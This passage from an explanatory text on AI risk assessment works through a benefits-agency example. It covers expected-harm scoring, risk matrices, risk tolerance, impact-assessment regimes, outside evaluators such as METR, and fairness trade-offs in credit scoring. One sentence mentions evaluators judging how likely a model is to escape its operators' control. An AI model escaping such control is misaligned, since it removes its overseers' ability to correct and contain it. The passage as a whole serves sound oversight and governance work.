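| One claimant, one official | 0.04 × 3.5 = 0.14 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | Missed fraud |
| Two claimants, one official | 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 | 0.10 × 1.67 = 0.17 | Missed fraud |
| Three claimants, one official | 0.04 × 4.25 = 0.17 | 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 | Wrongful suspension |

The ranking changes between the third row and the last because the organiser has invited two more claimants. The participants' views and the software's errors stay the same. The organiser therefore determines the ranking by allocating the seats, perhaps without noticing. If w is the claimants' share of the seats, wrongful suspension scores 0.08 + 0.12w and missed fraud scores 0.30 − 0.20w. The two scores are equal when w is 0.6875, so claimants need more than about 69% of the seats for their main concern, wrongful suspension, to rank first.

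No share of seats is obviously correct. Claimants greatly outnumber officials, which might justify giving them most of the seats. But the officials also speak for taxpayers, who are even more numerous, and for honest claimants whose benefits might shrink if fraud drained the budget. Averaging is also just one way to combine opinions, and it gives members a reason to exaggerate. On the panel of four, the official could restore the original order by giving missed fraud a 5 instead of a 3, which would raise its score to 0.20.

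Part of the gap between the scores may come from missing information. An official who thinks of a suspension as a short delay might give it a 4 after learning that some tenants face eviction within weeks. Organisers can also describe each point on the scale, for example by defining 5 as losing one's home or going without food, so that a claimant's 5 and an official's 5 are more likely to mean the same thing. These descriptions don't remove disagreement between people who know the same facts but weigh them differently, and someone still has to decide how large a loss of public money gets the same score as losing a home.

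Some harms cannot be scored. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) separates material harms, such as financial loss, from immaterial ones, such as damage to dignity or autonomy. NIST warns that a risk is not high or low just because it cannot be measured, and asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. A documented but unscored risk is easy to overlook in a ranked list of numbers.

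Expected harm also doesn't show how harms are distributed. Four hundred suspensions spread across a country over a year have the same expected total as 400 in one town in one week after a faulty update, but the second case could overwhelm the local food bank and the appeals office. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among the factors that can make harm severe or catastrophic. This matters especially when many agencies rely on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake at once.

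### Risk matrices

Organisations without good probability estimates often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. The cells are usually coloured green, yellow or red. Many versions number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, so every risk gets a score between 1 and 25.

The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst. Part of the problem is that band numbers are ordinal, which means they only rank things. Multiplying them treats severity 4 as twice as bad as severity 2, when the ranking shows only that it is worse.

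In the benefits panel example, suppose that probability band 2 runs from 1% to 5% and band 3 from 5% to 20%. Wrongful suspension, at 4%, falls in band 2, and missed fraud, at 10%, falls in band 3. For the panel with one claimant and one official, the matrix scores are 2 × 3.5 = 7 for wrongful suspension and 3 × 2 = 6 for missed fraud. Wrongful suspension now ranks first, whereas missed fraud ranked first under the original probabilities. The bands reverse the ranking because missed fraud is 2.5 times as likely as wrongful suspension, but its band number is only 1.5 times as high.

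The severity scores in the earlier table are also ordinal, so keeping the exact probabilities does not fully solve the problem. Suppose each step on the scale is twice as bad as the last, so that the five levels count as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Everyone's answers stay in the same order. With one claimant and one official, average severity becomes 9 for wrongful suspension and 2.5 for missed fraud. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.25, which reverses the ranking again. A panel that has agreed only on the order of the severity levels has not provided enough information to justify either ranking.

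Cox also showed that matrices can treat very different risks as equal and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the probability bands are the same as before and severity band 3 runs from $10,000 to $100,000. A 4.5% chance of losing $90,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6, and a 6% chance of losing $12,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9. The expected losses are $4,050 and $720, so the matrix gives the higher score to a risk less than a fifth as large. Such errors are most likely when rarer harms tend to be more severe, as is common. Cox found that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

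Defenders of matrices usually argue that they take little effort, that they make people discuss each hazard, and that a broad band is more honest than a made-up decimal. Cox's criticisms leave the first two points mostly intact. A team can use a matrix to start a discussion, as long as it doesn't use the scores to allocate money. Where estimates exist, it is safer to keep probabilities as percentages with a range, describe severity in natural units such as weeks without income, and check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable scales. If the ranking changes, the panel is choosing between values and should discuss them directly.

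### Who sets the tolerance

A risk score is a reason to act only when someone compares it with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a decision-maker is prepared to accept. ISO asks the organisation to specify how much risk it may take, and of what type, at the start of the assessment. These criteria should reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources. The organisation should also consider stakeholders' views when setting them, but this consultation gives stakeholders no right to decide.

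NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness "to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", but doesn't prescribe a level. The definition is misleading for the welfare agency, which accepts the risk of wrongful suspension although claimants bear most of it. NIST expects laws, professional standards and community norms to influence the tolerance, and tells organisations to define a reasonable one where no guidelines exist. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not be easy to apply in some settings where people cannot yet specify a tolerance.

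Suppose the agency accepts any score up to 0.15. With one claimant and one official on the panel, missed fraud scores 0.20 and wrongful suspension scores 0.14. Only missed fraud is over the limit, so the agency hires investigators. With three claimants and one official, wrongful suspension scores 0.17 and missed fraud scores 0.15, so the agency spends the money on checking suspensions instead. If the agency accepted scores up to 0.20, it would not have to act on either panel's scores.

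An organisation's risk tolerance can even determine whether it consults the people affected. NIST recommends consulting affected communities about measurements "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation with a high tolerance could therefore conclude that it has little need to consult the people most likely to object to that tolerance. At a 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Rayya El Zein of the non-profit Code for Science & Society described AI risk management as a question of who deserves safety, who will provide it and at what cost. An organisation answers that question when it sets its tolerance levels, usually without stating the answer.

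An organisation can set its risk limits before it sees the scores. Barrett and colleagues advise developers of general-purpose models to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to check them before each major investment in development or deployment. Limits set early are harder to loosen to suit a product the company already wants to release, but that doesn't make them fair to outsiders, who may have had no part in setting them.

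### Treatment and review

Treatment is ISO's word for what an organisation does about a risk. The agency could avoid the risk of wrongful suspension by not using the software, lower its probability by having a caseworker check every flag, or reduce its severity by paying emergency money within two days. It could share the risk through a contract that makes the software company pay compensation, though this protects the agency's budget more than a tenant's home. Or it could retain the risk and do nothing more.

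ISO notes that equally effective treatments may not be equally acceptable to stakeholders, and that a treatment can create new risks. If the agency requires stronger evidence before the software flags a claim, it will suspend fewer honest claimants but miss more fraud. Checks by caseworkers may reduce both errors, but they use staff time that could go to new applicants. Each treatment therefore places burdens on people as well as reducing harm, and the cheapest one for the agency may leave claimants with the largest share of those burdens.

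NIST asks organisations to document residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, for a system's buyers and end users. In the agency, the end users are caseworkers, so a document written only for them would not reach the claimants. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST recommends that organisations give affected people ways to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and that they inform them of incidents.

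The last step is review, after which the process starts again. ISO asks for monitoring at every stage, since a treatment may fail or circumstances may change. The agency has to choose what to monitor. If it tracks recovered money every week and successful appeals once a year, it will notice a fall in fraud detection long before a rise in wrongful suspensions. It also needs to decide in advance who may switch the software off, and on what evidence.

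### Rights against risk scores

Some critics reject the calculation itself, arguing that a person who qualifies for a benefit has a right to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat ordinary cards however many there are. An expected-harm calculation gives rights no such priority, so enough missed fraud could outweigh any number of wrongful suspensions. Even with the claimants' own severity scores, missed fraud would become the greater expected harm if its probability rose from 0.10 to 0.25, since 0.25 × 1 is more than 0.04 × 5.

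The critics also object that one person bears the loss while others benefit. A patient who risks side effects to cure an illness trades one personal harm for another, whereas the agency trades one person's rent for savings spread over millions of taxpayers, without that person's agreement. Adding the loss and the savings together treats them as if they happened to a single person.

The main reply is that limited resources force an agency to set priorities whether or not it writes down a score. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources, because no organisation can prevent every failure. A caseworker who spends an hour on a suspended claim can't spend it on a new applicant, who may have an equally strong right to be paid. Human caseworkers also suspend claims wrongly, so a right never to face any chance of error would rule out checking claims at all. An agency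 that refuses to rank its risks will still help some people before others, and may do so by accident or because they complain the most.

This reply shows that agencies must set priorities, but not that all harms should be added together. European law offers another way to set priorities. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Ferrigno and colleagues, who wrote with the Act in mind, propose to resolve conflicts between rights through a proportionality test. In the usual form of this test, a measure must serve a legitimate aim, help to achieve that aim, do no more harm than any equally effective alternative, and bring enough benefit to justify the remaining harm.

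Ferrigno and colleagues propose first breaking a broad use of AI into specific scenarios, then identifying the legal duties and rights that each one affects. Their method relies on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. This allows for exceptions that a fixed severity score cannot accommodate. For example, a caseworker might conclude that a claimant who missed three interviews should lose payments, but withdraw that conclusion on learning that the claimant was in hospital.

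Proportionality still involves weighing, so it won't satisfy someone who regards rights as absolute. But its third question, whether a gentler solution exists, can change the outcome, because ranking harms by severity doesn't answer it. Suppose the agency could continue payments while a caseworker investigates, and would lose very little money by doing so. Automatic suspension would then fail the test, even if every panel had ranked missed fraud first.

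Scarcity is also much less of a problem for rights to a procedure. An agency can guarantee that nobody loses payments before receiving notice, reasons and a decision by a human official, and can budget for the staff, even though it cannot guarantee that it will never suspend an honest claimant. It can treat these guarantees as red lines and rank the remaining risks by expected harm. NIST's framework has a rough equivalent, since it calls for development and deployment to stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring. Under that framework, however, the organisation judges what is unacceptable, whereas a claimant with a legal right to notice can enforce it against the agency.

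Such guarantees also cost money, and enough of them would use up the budget that the ranking was meant to allocate. Officials may want to exempt cases of suspected organised fraud, because advance notice could give suspects time to hide the money. Claimants may object that the agency will soon apply this exemption to almost every case.

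## Impact assessments that involve affected people and outside checkers

Even if the benefits agency promised claimants every guarantee they asked for, they might still be unable to tell whether officials had estimated the risks honestly. An impact assessment can partly solve this problem. It is a documented study, normally done before deployment, of how a system may affect people and what the organisation will do about it. Because it is written down, someone outside the agency can in principle read it and object. Its value to claimants depends on who contributes to it and what happens after a bad result.

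### Four instruments compared

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system rather than build it) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. HUDERIA is an impact assessment method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is an international standard with guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

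| | Article 27 | HUDERIA | Canada | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Nobody, unless a state makes it compulsory | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Nobody, unless a contract or policy requires it |
| When | Before first use, with updates | From planning onwards, with repeated reviews | At the design stage and again before launch | When the organisation decides, and after significant changes |
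| Whom they must consult | Nobody | Affected people, "as appropriate" | Legal advisers and, above the lowest level, expert reviewers | Nobody, though they should identify interested parties |
| What they publish | Public authorities register a summary | Nothing compulsory | The final results | Whatever the organisation chooses |
| Whether a bad result stops deployment | Not by itself | Only if the organisation or a state decides so | Systems at the top level need the Treasury Board's approval | Only if the organisation's own limits forbid the use |

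None of the four gives affected people the right to decide. Canada comes closest to an outside veto, but the Treasury Board, which gives the approval, is a committee of ministers, so the government is approving its own systems.

### The European duty and its timetable

As of early December 2026, nobody has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

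Systems already in use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other older systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the new starting date. A bank that installs a credit-scoring program in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to assess it.

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, objects in *AI Omnibus* that the delay withholds much-needed protection. It predicts that companies will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. The exemption for older systems gives them a reason to do so.

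The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires organisations to assess any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. If the risk remains high despite safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, as Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* explains. The authority can then forbid the processing. Organisations must also seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", a requirement that leaves organisations a lot of discretion but goes further than Article 27.

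Once Article 27 applies, it will probably cover the benefits agency, because the Act treats decisions about eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. It will also cover banks that use AI to score borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health insurance. The Act treats hiring software as high-risk too, but Article 27 won't cover a private employer that uses AI to sift job applications unless the employer provides a public service.

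*Article 27*, in the European Commission's online edition, lists what the assessment must contain. The agency would describe how its caseworkers use the software, over what period and how often. It would use information from the software company to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face. It would also describe human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The agency may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the software company. This saves work, but the company's assessment is unlikely to explain how long this agency takes to hear an appeal.

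Consultation appears only in the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Recitals impose no duties of their own, so an agency can comply without talking to any claimants. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate.

When the agency has finished the assessment, it must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but it does not have to wait for approval. Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali*, an Italian analysis from April 2026, describes the procedure as self-assessment without compulsory outside control. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public, but banks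 and insurers do not have to.

The Omnibus also changed how the two European assessments relate. The original wording required the rights assessment to complement the data protection assessment. Deployers may now refer to sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. This avoids writing the same description twice, but the two assessments have different subjects. A data protection assessment might thoroughly cover who can read a claimant's file without mentioning the rent that the claimant can't pay during a suspension. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, is to provide a questionnaire that allows for cross-references, but had not issued one by April 2026.

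*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, so member states may demand stricter scrutiny before deployment. If that reading is right, a state could require public bodies to consult claimants. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases for public authorities that want to do more than fill in a form.

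### HUDERIA and the severity of harm

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) gives affected people a much larger role, but it has no legal force. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drafted the original proposal. Public and private organisations can use the method, and states can adopt all or part of it.

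The method has four elements. The first is a context-based risk analysis, in which assessors collect and map information about the system's purpose, design and setting, and ask whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. The second is a stakeholder engagement process, in which they work out who may be affected, reflect on how their own backgrounds could limit what they notice, set objectives and choose a method such as interviews or workshops. The third is the risk and impact assessment itself, and the fourth is a mitigation plan, which should include ways for people to obtain a remedy.

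The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page lists four variables for judging an impact: scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three describe severity. Scale is how serious the harm is for each person, scope is how many people it reaches, and reversibility is how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation.

Claimants could change the agency's judgement of scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Suppose officials regard a wrongful suspension as a moderate harm to 400 people, fully reversible because the agency repays the missing money. Claimants might reply that repayment does not restore a lost tenancy, so the harm is more serious and not fully reversible. They might add that a suspension affects partners and children, so the scope is closer to 1,000 people. And if they know others who were wrongly suspended but never appealed, the agency's estimate of probability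 is too low.

In 2022, the Turing Institute's researchers proposed turning such judgements into a number by adding scores for the gravity of a harm (1 to 4), the number of people affected (0.5 to 2) and the likelihood of the harm (1 to 4). Suppose officials score wrongful suspension 2 for gravity, 0.5 for the number of people affected and 2 for likelihood, a total of 4.5. If the claimants' evidence raises gravity and likelihood to 3 each, the total becomes 6.5. Correcting the number of people affected from 400 to 1,000 doesn't change the total, because the lowest band extends to 10,000.

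The narrow range of scores for the number of people affected partly addresses critics' objection to adding up harms across people. Moving from the smallest group to the largest adds only 1.5 points, while moving from the mildest harm to the gravest adds 3. A minor inconvenience to millions therefore cannot outrank a catastrophe for a few hundred people if both are equally likely. But the scores are still ordinal, so their sum has the same weakness as a risk matrix.

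The claimants' influence also depends on the agency's choices. The first element comes before the engagement, and an agency that finds little risk then has less reason to consult anyone else. The agency also chooses whom to invite, and its staff enter the scores. If a claimant disagrees with a score, such as a 2 for gravity, the method gives them no right to make the staff change it.

### Canada's questionnaire and the ISO standard

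Canadian departments answer roughly a hundred questions about a system's purpose, data, design and effects, and about the precautions they have taken. Their answers produce a raw impact score, which is converted to a percentage of the maximum and used to assign the system to one of four levels. Level I ends at 25%, level II at 50% and level III at 75%. Higher levels bring stricter duties. For example, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, and a system at level III needs the approval of the department's most senior official.

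Precautions can lower the level, because a department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its raw score cut by 15%. Suppose the benefits agency were Canadian and its software scored 56%, which is level III. With enough mitigation points, the score would fall to 56 × 0.85 = 47.6%, which is level II, and the agency could let the software decide without a human.

Some of those points are for consulting people inside and outside the department. This gives officials a reason to consult, but they earn the points simply by holding a consultation. Claimants who argue for human decisions in a consultation could therefore help the department reach the threshold at which human decisions are no longer required.

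Canada opens its assessments to outsiders more than the others do. Departments must publish the results, so a journalist or an advocacy group can compare the answers with what claimants experience. From level II upwards, experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary before launch. The experts may work elsewhere in government, and their job is to find technical and legal faults, not to represent claimants.

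ISO/IEC 42005 helps an organisation design its own impact assessment procedure. It covers when to do an assessment, what it should include, who is responsible for it, and the benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. The organisation also sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and decides who must approve such uses. A company could follow this guidance and give an ethics committee a real veto, or follow it and set thresholds that none of its products will ever reach.

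### How assessors work in practice

Data protection assessments have been compulsory in the EU since 2018, so they offer the best evidence of what organisations may do with Article 27. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. They included lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers (who advise an organisation on privacy law and monitor its compliance). Nineteen worked in Europe, most had long experience, and several had carried out more than a hundred assessments.

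Twenty-one of them discussed involving data subjects, the people whose data an organisation uses. Eleven said this rarely or never happened, and five said they did it, through methods such as surveys and focus groups. One auditor said their clients saw no reason to include data subjects, and others mentioned cost, confidentiality and the difficulty of reaching millions of customers. Six treated an employee council as representing data subjects, which makes sense for software that monitors staff but not for software that assesses customers. Only five of the 26 recommended involving data subjects.

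Publication was also uncommon. Of the 21 who discussed it, ten said organisations did not publish their assessments and five said they published theirs. One described clients putting finished reports aside and forgetting them. This matters for Article 27, because banks and insurers will have no duty to publish, and public authorities will have to release only a summary.

The interviewees had trouble judging the quality of an assessment. Twelve had no explicit criterion for a good one, and nine looked at whether it was complete. One interviewee pointed out that a template can ensure that every box is filled in but not that the answers are right. Half of the 24 who compared light and detailed approaches used or had seen a light one, and some called it box-ticking. Several said that assessments were often an afterthought, done when a project was harder to change.

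Organisations answer preliminary questions to determine whether they need a full assessment, and a wrong answer can let them avoid one. One interviewee warned that staff who are simply asked whether a project uses personal data may answer no by mistake. Asking about specific types of data, such as names and fingerprints, makes this mistake less likely. The benefits agency could have a similar problem if it asks staff whether its software "makes decisions", since they may believe that it only flags cases.

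A bad result sometimes stopped a project. One interviewee blocked activities whose risks were too high, and another would stop a project if the whole project was high-risk. In other organisations, senior managers could formally accept a high risk, or let a project proceed while staff worked on the safeguards. One interviewee questioned the scores used to make such decisions, because privacy harms and benefits fall on different people and can't be compared.

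Wairimu and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and referrals, so the counts are not estimates for the whole profession. People who agree to an hour-long interview about assessments probably take them more seriously than average, which suggests that ordinary practice is no better. The interviewees described their own work, and nobody checked their accounts against the documents. Still, the finding about data subjects matches the survey by Kallina and colleagues, in which AI developers rarely involved the non-users they expected to affect. A legal duty to assess seems to have done little to change this where consultation remained optional.

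### Fairness criteria written by affected people

Some organisations may leave affected people out because they doubt that untrained people can contribute to a technical assessment. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether untrained people can do so in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. They recruited 18 people with no training or work experience in AI and asked each to define fairness for a program that labels loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The program was a simple statistical model trained on about 800 of 1,000 German credit records, and it was right about 76% of the time.

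Each session lasted about 95 minutes. Participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard measures, such as demographic parity, which compares the rates at which two groups receive a favourable result. Participants could use an interactive tool to choose a standard measure, combine several or build a new one, and to set the largest amount of unfairness they would accept. When the tool could not express an idea, a researcher programmed it during the session. Participants then saw how the model performed on their criteria.

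The choice of limit can change whether the program passes. Suppose it approves 70% of men and 60% of women. Under a common convention, a program passes if the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher one. Here the lower rate is about 86% of the higher one, so the program passes. A participant who accepts a gap of no more than five percentage points would fail it, because the gap is ten points.

People can also choose which groups to compare. One participant wanted to know how often the program approved good credit risks among foreign workers who had been late with payments. Expert checks on this dataset commonly treat foreign workers as a single group, which can hide a low approval rate among those with late payments. Suppose 200 foreign workers are good risks, and 20 of them have a record of late payment. If the program approves 171 of the other 180 but only eight of the 20, its overall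 approval rate for the 200 is 89.5%. That is close to, say, 90% for everyone else, even though the program rejects 12 of the 20 workers with late payments.

Participants produced some criteria about the model's results and others about how it reached them. A procedural criterion might require that gender play no part in the decision, or that being a foreign worker count for less than credit history. Luo and colleagues also found that people developed their ideas of fairness as they related them to the model's features, such as age or the purpose of the loan.

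The study shows that people without expertise can write testable criteria when they have a good tool and a researcher beside them. It is weaker evidence that a bank would use those criteria, since no lender had agreed to act on the results. The researchers recruited participants through a university's notices and social media channels. Twelve had previously had a loan approved, five had never had a loan and one did not say, so the sample may have included few or no people whom a bank had turned down. A bank would also have to choose among the 18 participants' different criteria.

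### The difference between impacts and harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which assessors record as stand-ins for harms. The organisation and the body that holds it to account construct these impacts from things they can describe, measure and reduce, so harms that don't fit the available methods are left out. Even with a careful and well-funded assessment, the organisation can then manage every impact on its list without doing much about the harms people suffer.

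The benefits agency might record the rate of wrongful suspensions and the number of days before it restores payments. Both are sensible measures, but the agency could improve both even if some claimants became so afraid of being accused that they stopped claiming money they are entitled to. Neither measure would include these people. The agency's costs would fall, and its figures might even improve, because people who have left the system can't be wrongly suspended.

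Accountability requires some kind of measure. If the agency promised only to "avoid harm", nobody could show that it had failed. Metcalf and colleagues accept this. Rather than abandon impact assessments, they want the people who bear the harms to help construct the impacts, so that the impacts stay closer to the harms. For example, a claimants' group could insist that the agency use its own records to count people who withdraw after receiving a letter about fraud.

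The fairness study partly supports this reply, because its participants wrote measures that experts had not supplied. It also illustrates the objection, because participants used the tool to express ideas based on the features of a model that somebody else had built. Someone who thought that banks should not score people by computer at all could not have expressed that view in the tool.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst defends assessments on different grounds in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Selbst expects companies to resist or dilute them, but argues that regulators can still learn from the documents how companies make decisions and which problems companies can foresee, and can use this to write better rules later. This defence requires that someone outside the company can read the documents. It works for Canada's published results, but much less well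 for the reports that privacy professionals described, which mostly stayed inside the organisation.

Both replies therefore require someone outside the organisation with the power to reject its choice of measures. If the agency alone decides what counts as an impact, claimants can submit evidence about the impacts it lists but can't add others.

### Who checks the assessor

In Europe, part of this job falls to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. The AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, lets these bodies obtain documents that organisations keep under the Act, if the bodies need them for their work. They ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company or agency if it does not have them. An equality body could use this power to read the benefits agency's full assessment instead of the public summary.

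Large customers can sometimes obtain access by contract. Wairimu and colleagues interviewed a privacy professional who assesses cloud services for many organisations at once. These customers had negotiated together to secure audit rights, which a single small customer would probably not have had the bargaining power to obtain. Independent auditors could then check whether a supplier deleted data when it had promised to.

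Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to give outside evaluators access by agreement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

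OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
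| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI may request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

Evaluators with access similar to an employee's can come across problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. An agreed scope makes this less likely, though it may let a specialist study one question in more depth. Delaying a report can be reasonable when it describes a security flaw that the company has not yet repaired. But if a report appears only after a model's release, the public can no longer use it to argue against that release. Outsiders cannot easily judge redactions because they cannot see what the company removed. Evaluators could reduce this problem by marking every deletion and stating whether it affects their conclusions.

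Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The METR staff have similar daily access but less authority. A bank examiner works for a public regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't switch regulators because it dislikes the findings. METR is a private organisation working at Anthropic under terms Anthropic announced. It can put real pressure on the company by publishing a critical report that embarrasses it, but it has no legal power to compel a change.

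Even a fully independent evaluator would supply expertise but would not represent the people affected. METR's staff may be able to establish how likely a model is to escape its operators' control, but they were not elected or chosen by lot, and their skill gives them no special standing to decide how much of that risk other people should bear. A panel of citizens would have a better claim to discuss how much risk is tolerable, but it would be easy to mislead about the model if it had to rely on the company's own tests.

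The benefits agency's assessment needs both an outside auditor and claimants. An auditor can discover that the software suspends honest claimants twice as often as the agency reported. Claimants can explain how a suspension affects them and ask the auditor to look for harms the agency never listed, such as people giving up their claims. If the agency alone hires the auditor and writes the instructions, the audit may be accurate but still leave out the people who gave up.

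## What stakeholders disagree about, and how much

If the benefits agency hired an independent auditor, listened to claimants and corrected its figures, officials and claimants could accept every number in the assessment and still disagree about whether to use the software. Van de Poel's distinctions, such as how much weight a value should have and what it requires, cover part of this disagreement. Officials and claimants can also disagree about facts, or about who should bear a burden.

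### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements are about facts and forecasts. An official may believe that 4% of cases end in a wrongful suspension, while a claimants' group believes it is 8%. Evidence could settle this. For example, caseworkers could recheck a random sample of suspended claims. Forecasts are harder to settle because the evidence may arrive after the decision. If the two sides disagree about whether letters about fraud will discourage honest people from claiming next year, they could agree on which result would change each side's mind and then run a small trial before deciding.

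People can also agree on the facts and share the same values but weigh those values differently. Officials and claimants may both care about honest claimants and public money, yet score the severity of the two errors differently, as they did on the agency's risk panel. Once both sides know the consequences, more data will not help, but an argument might. A claimant could point out that the agency never stops a pension without a hearing and ask why housing benefit is different. The official then has to find a relevant difference or reconsider. Two consistent, well-informed people may still weigh the values differently.

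Sometimes the parties share a value but disagree about what it means in practice. An official may take fairness to mean applying the same rule to every claim, while a claimant may take it to mean that honest people in every district face the same chance of a wrongful suspension. Proof that the software meets the official's standard doesn't address the claimant's concern. The parties have to choose a measure, ideally after seeing the drawbacks of each one and whom it would affect.

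Finally, stakeholders disagree because their interests conflict. A caseworker might agree that the software is accurate and fair but still oppose it because it will eliminate their job. Compensation, such as retraining or a guaranteed post elsewhere, could end this disagreement if the caseworker trusts the agency to provide it. Compensation works less well when money cannot replace what is lost, such as a tenant's home of twenty years.

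Real disputes usually mix these kinds, and people sometimes present one as another. A software company that wants to make a sale may question the evidence of errors, because doubts about evidence sound better than a wish for revenue. One way to check whether a dispute is really about evidence is to ask each side what it would do if it were wrong about the disputed fact. If a side would not change its position, evidence will not end the disagreement.

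### Fairness in credit scoring

Lending gives a precise example of people who share a value and disagree about its meaning. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone it flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but it holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

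FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who would default. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the program fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom it flags.

The equation follows from these definitions. Correctly flagged defaulters make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV reliable borrowers among the flagged applicants. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the program wrongly flags. Dividing that share by 1 − p, the share of reliable borrowers, gives the false positive rate.

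Now suppose that the program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups, but that the default rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The false positive rates are

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the bank refuses 100 of the 500 reliable borrowers in A and 40 of the 800 in B. The bank can point out that refused applicants have the same 80% chance of default in both groups, while a reliable borrower in A can object that the bank is four times as likely to refuse reliable borrowers in A as in B. Both are correct.

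As long as the default rates differ and the program makes mistakes, the bank cannot equalise all three measures. It can equalise any two:

| What the bank equalises | What then differs | Effect per 1,000 applicants in each group |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (0.80) and FNR (0.20) | FPR is 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B | The bank refuses 100 reliable borrowers in A and 40 in B |
| PPV (0.80) and FPR (0.05) | FNR is 0.80 in A and 0.20 in B | The bank lends to 400 future defaulters in A instead of 100 |
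| FNR (0.20) and FPR (0.20) | PPV is 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B | The bank refuses 160 reliable borrowers in B instead of 40 |

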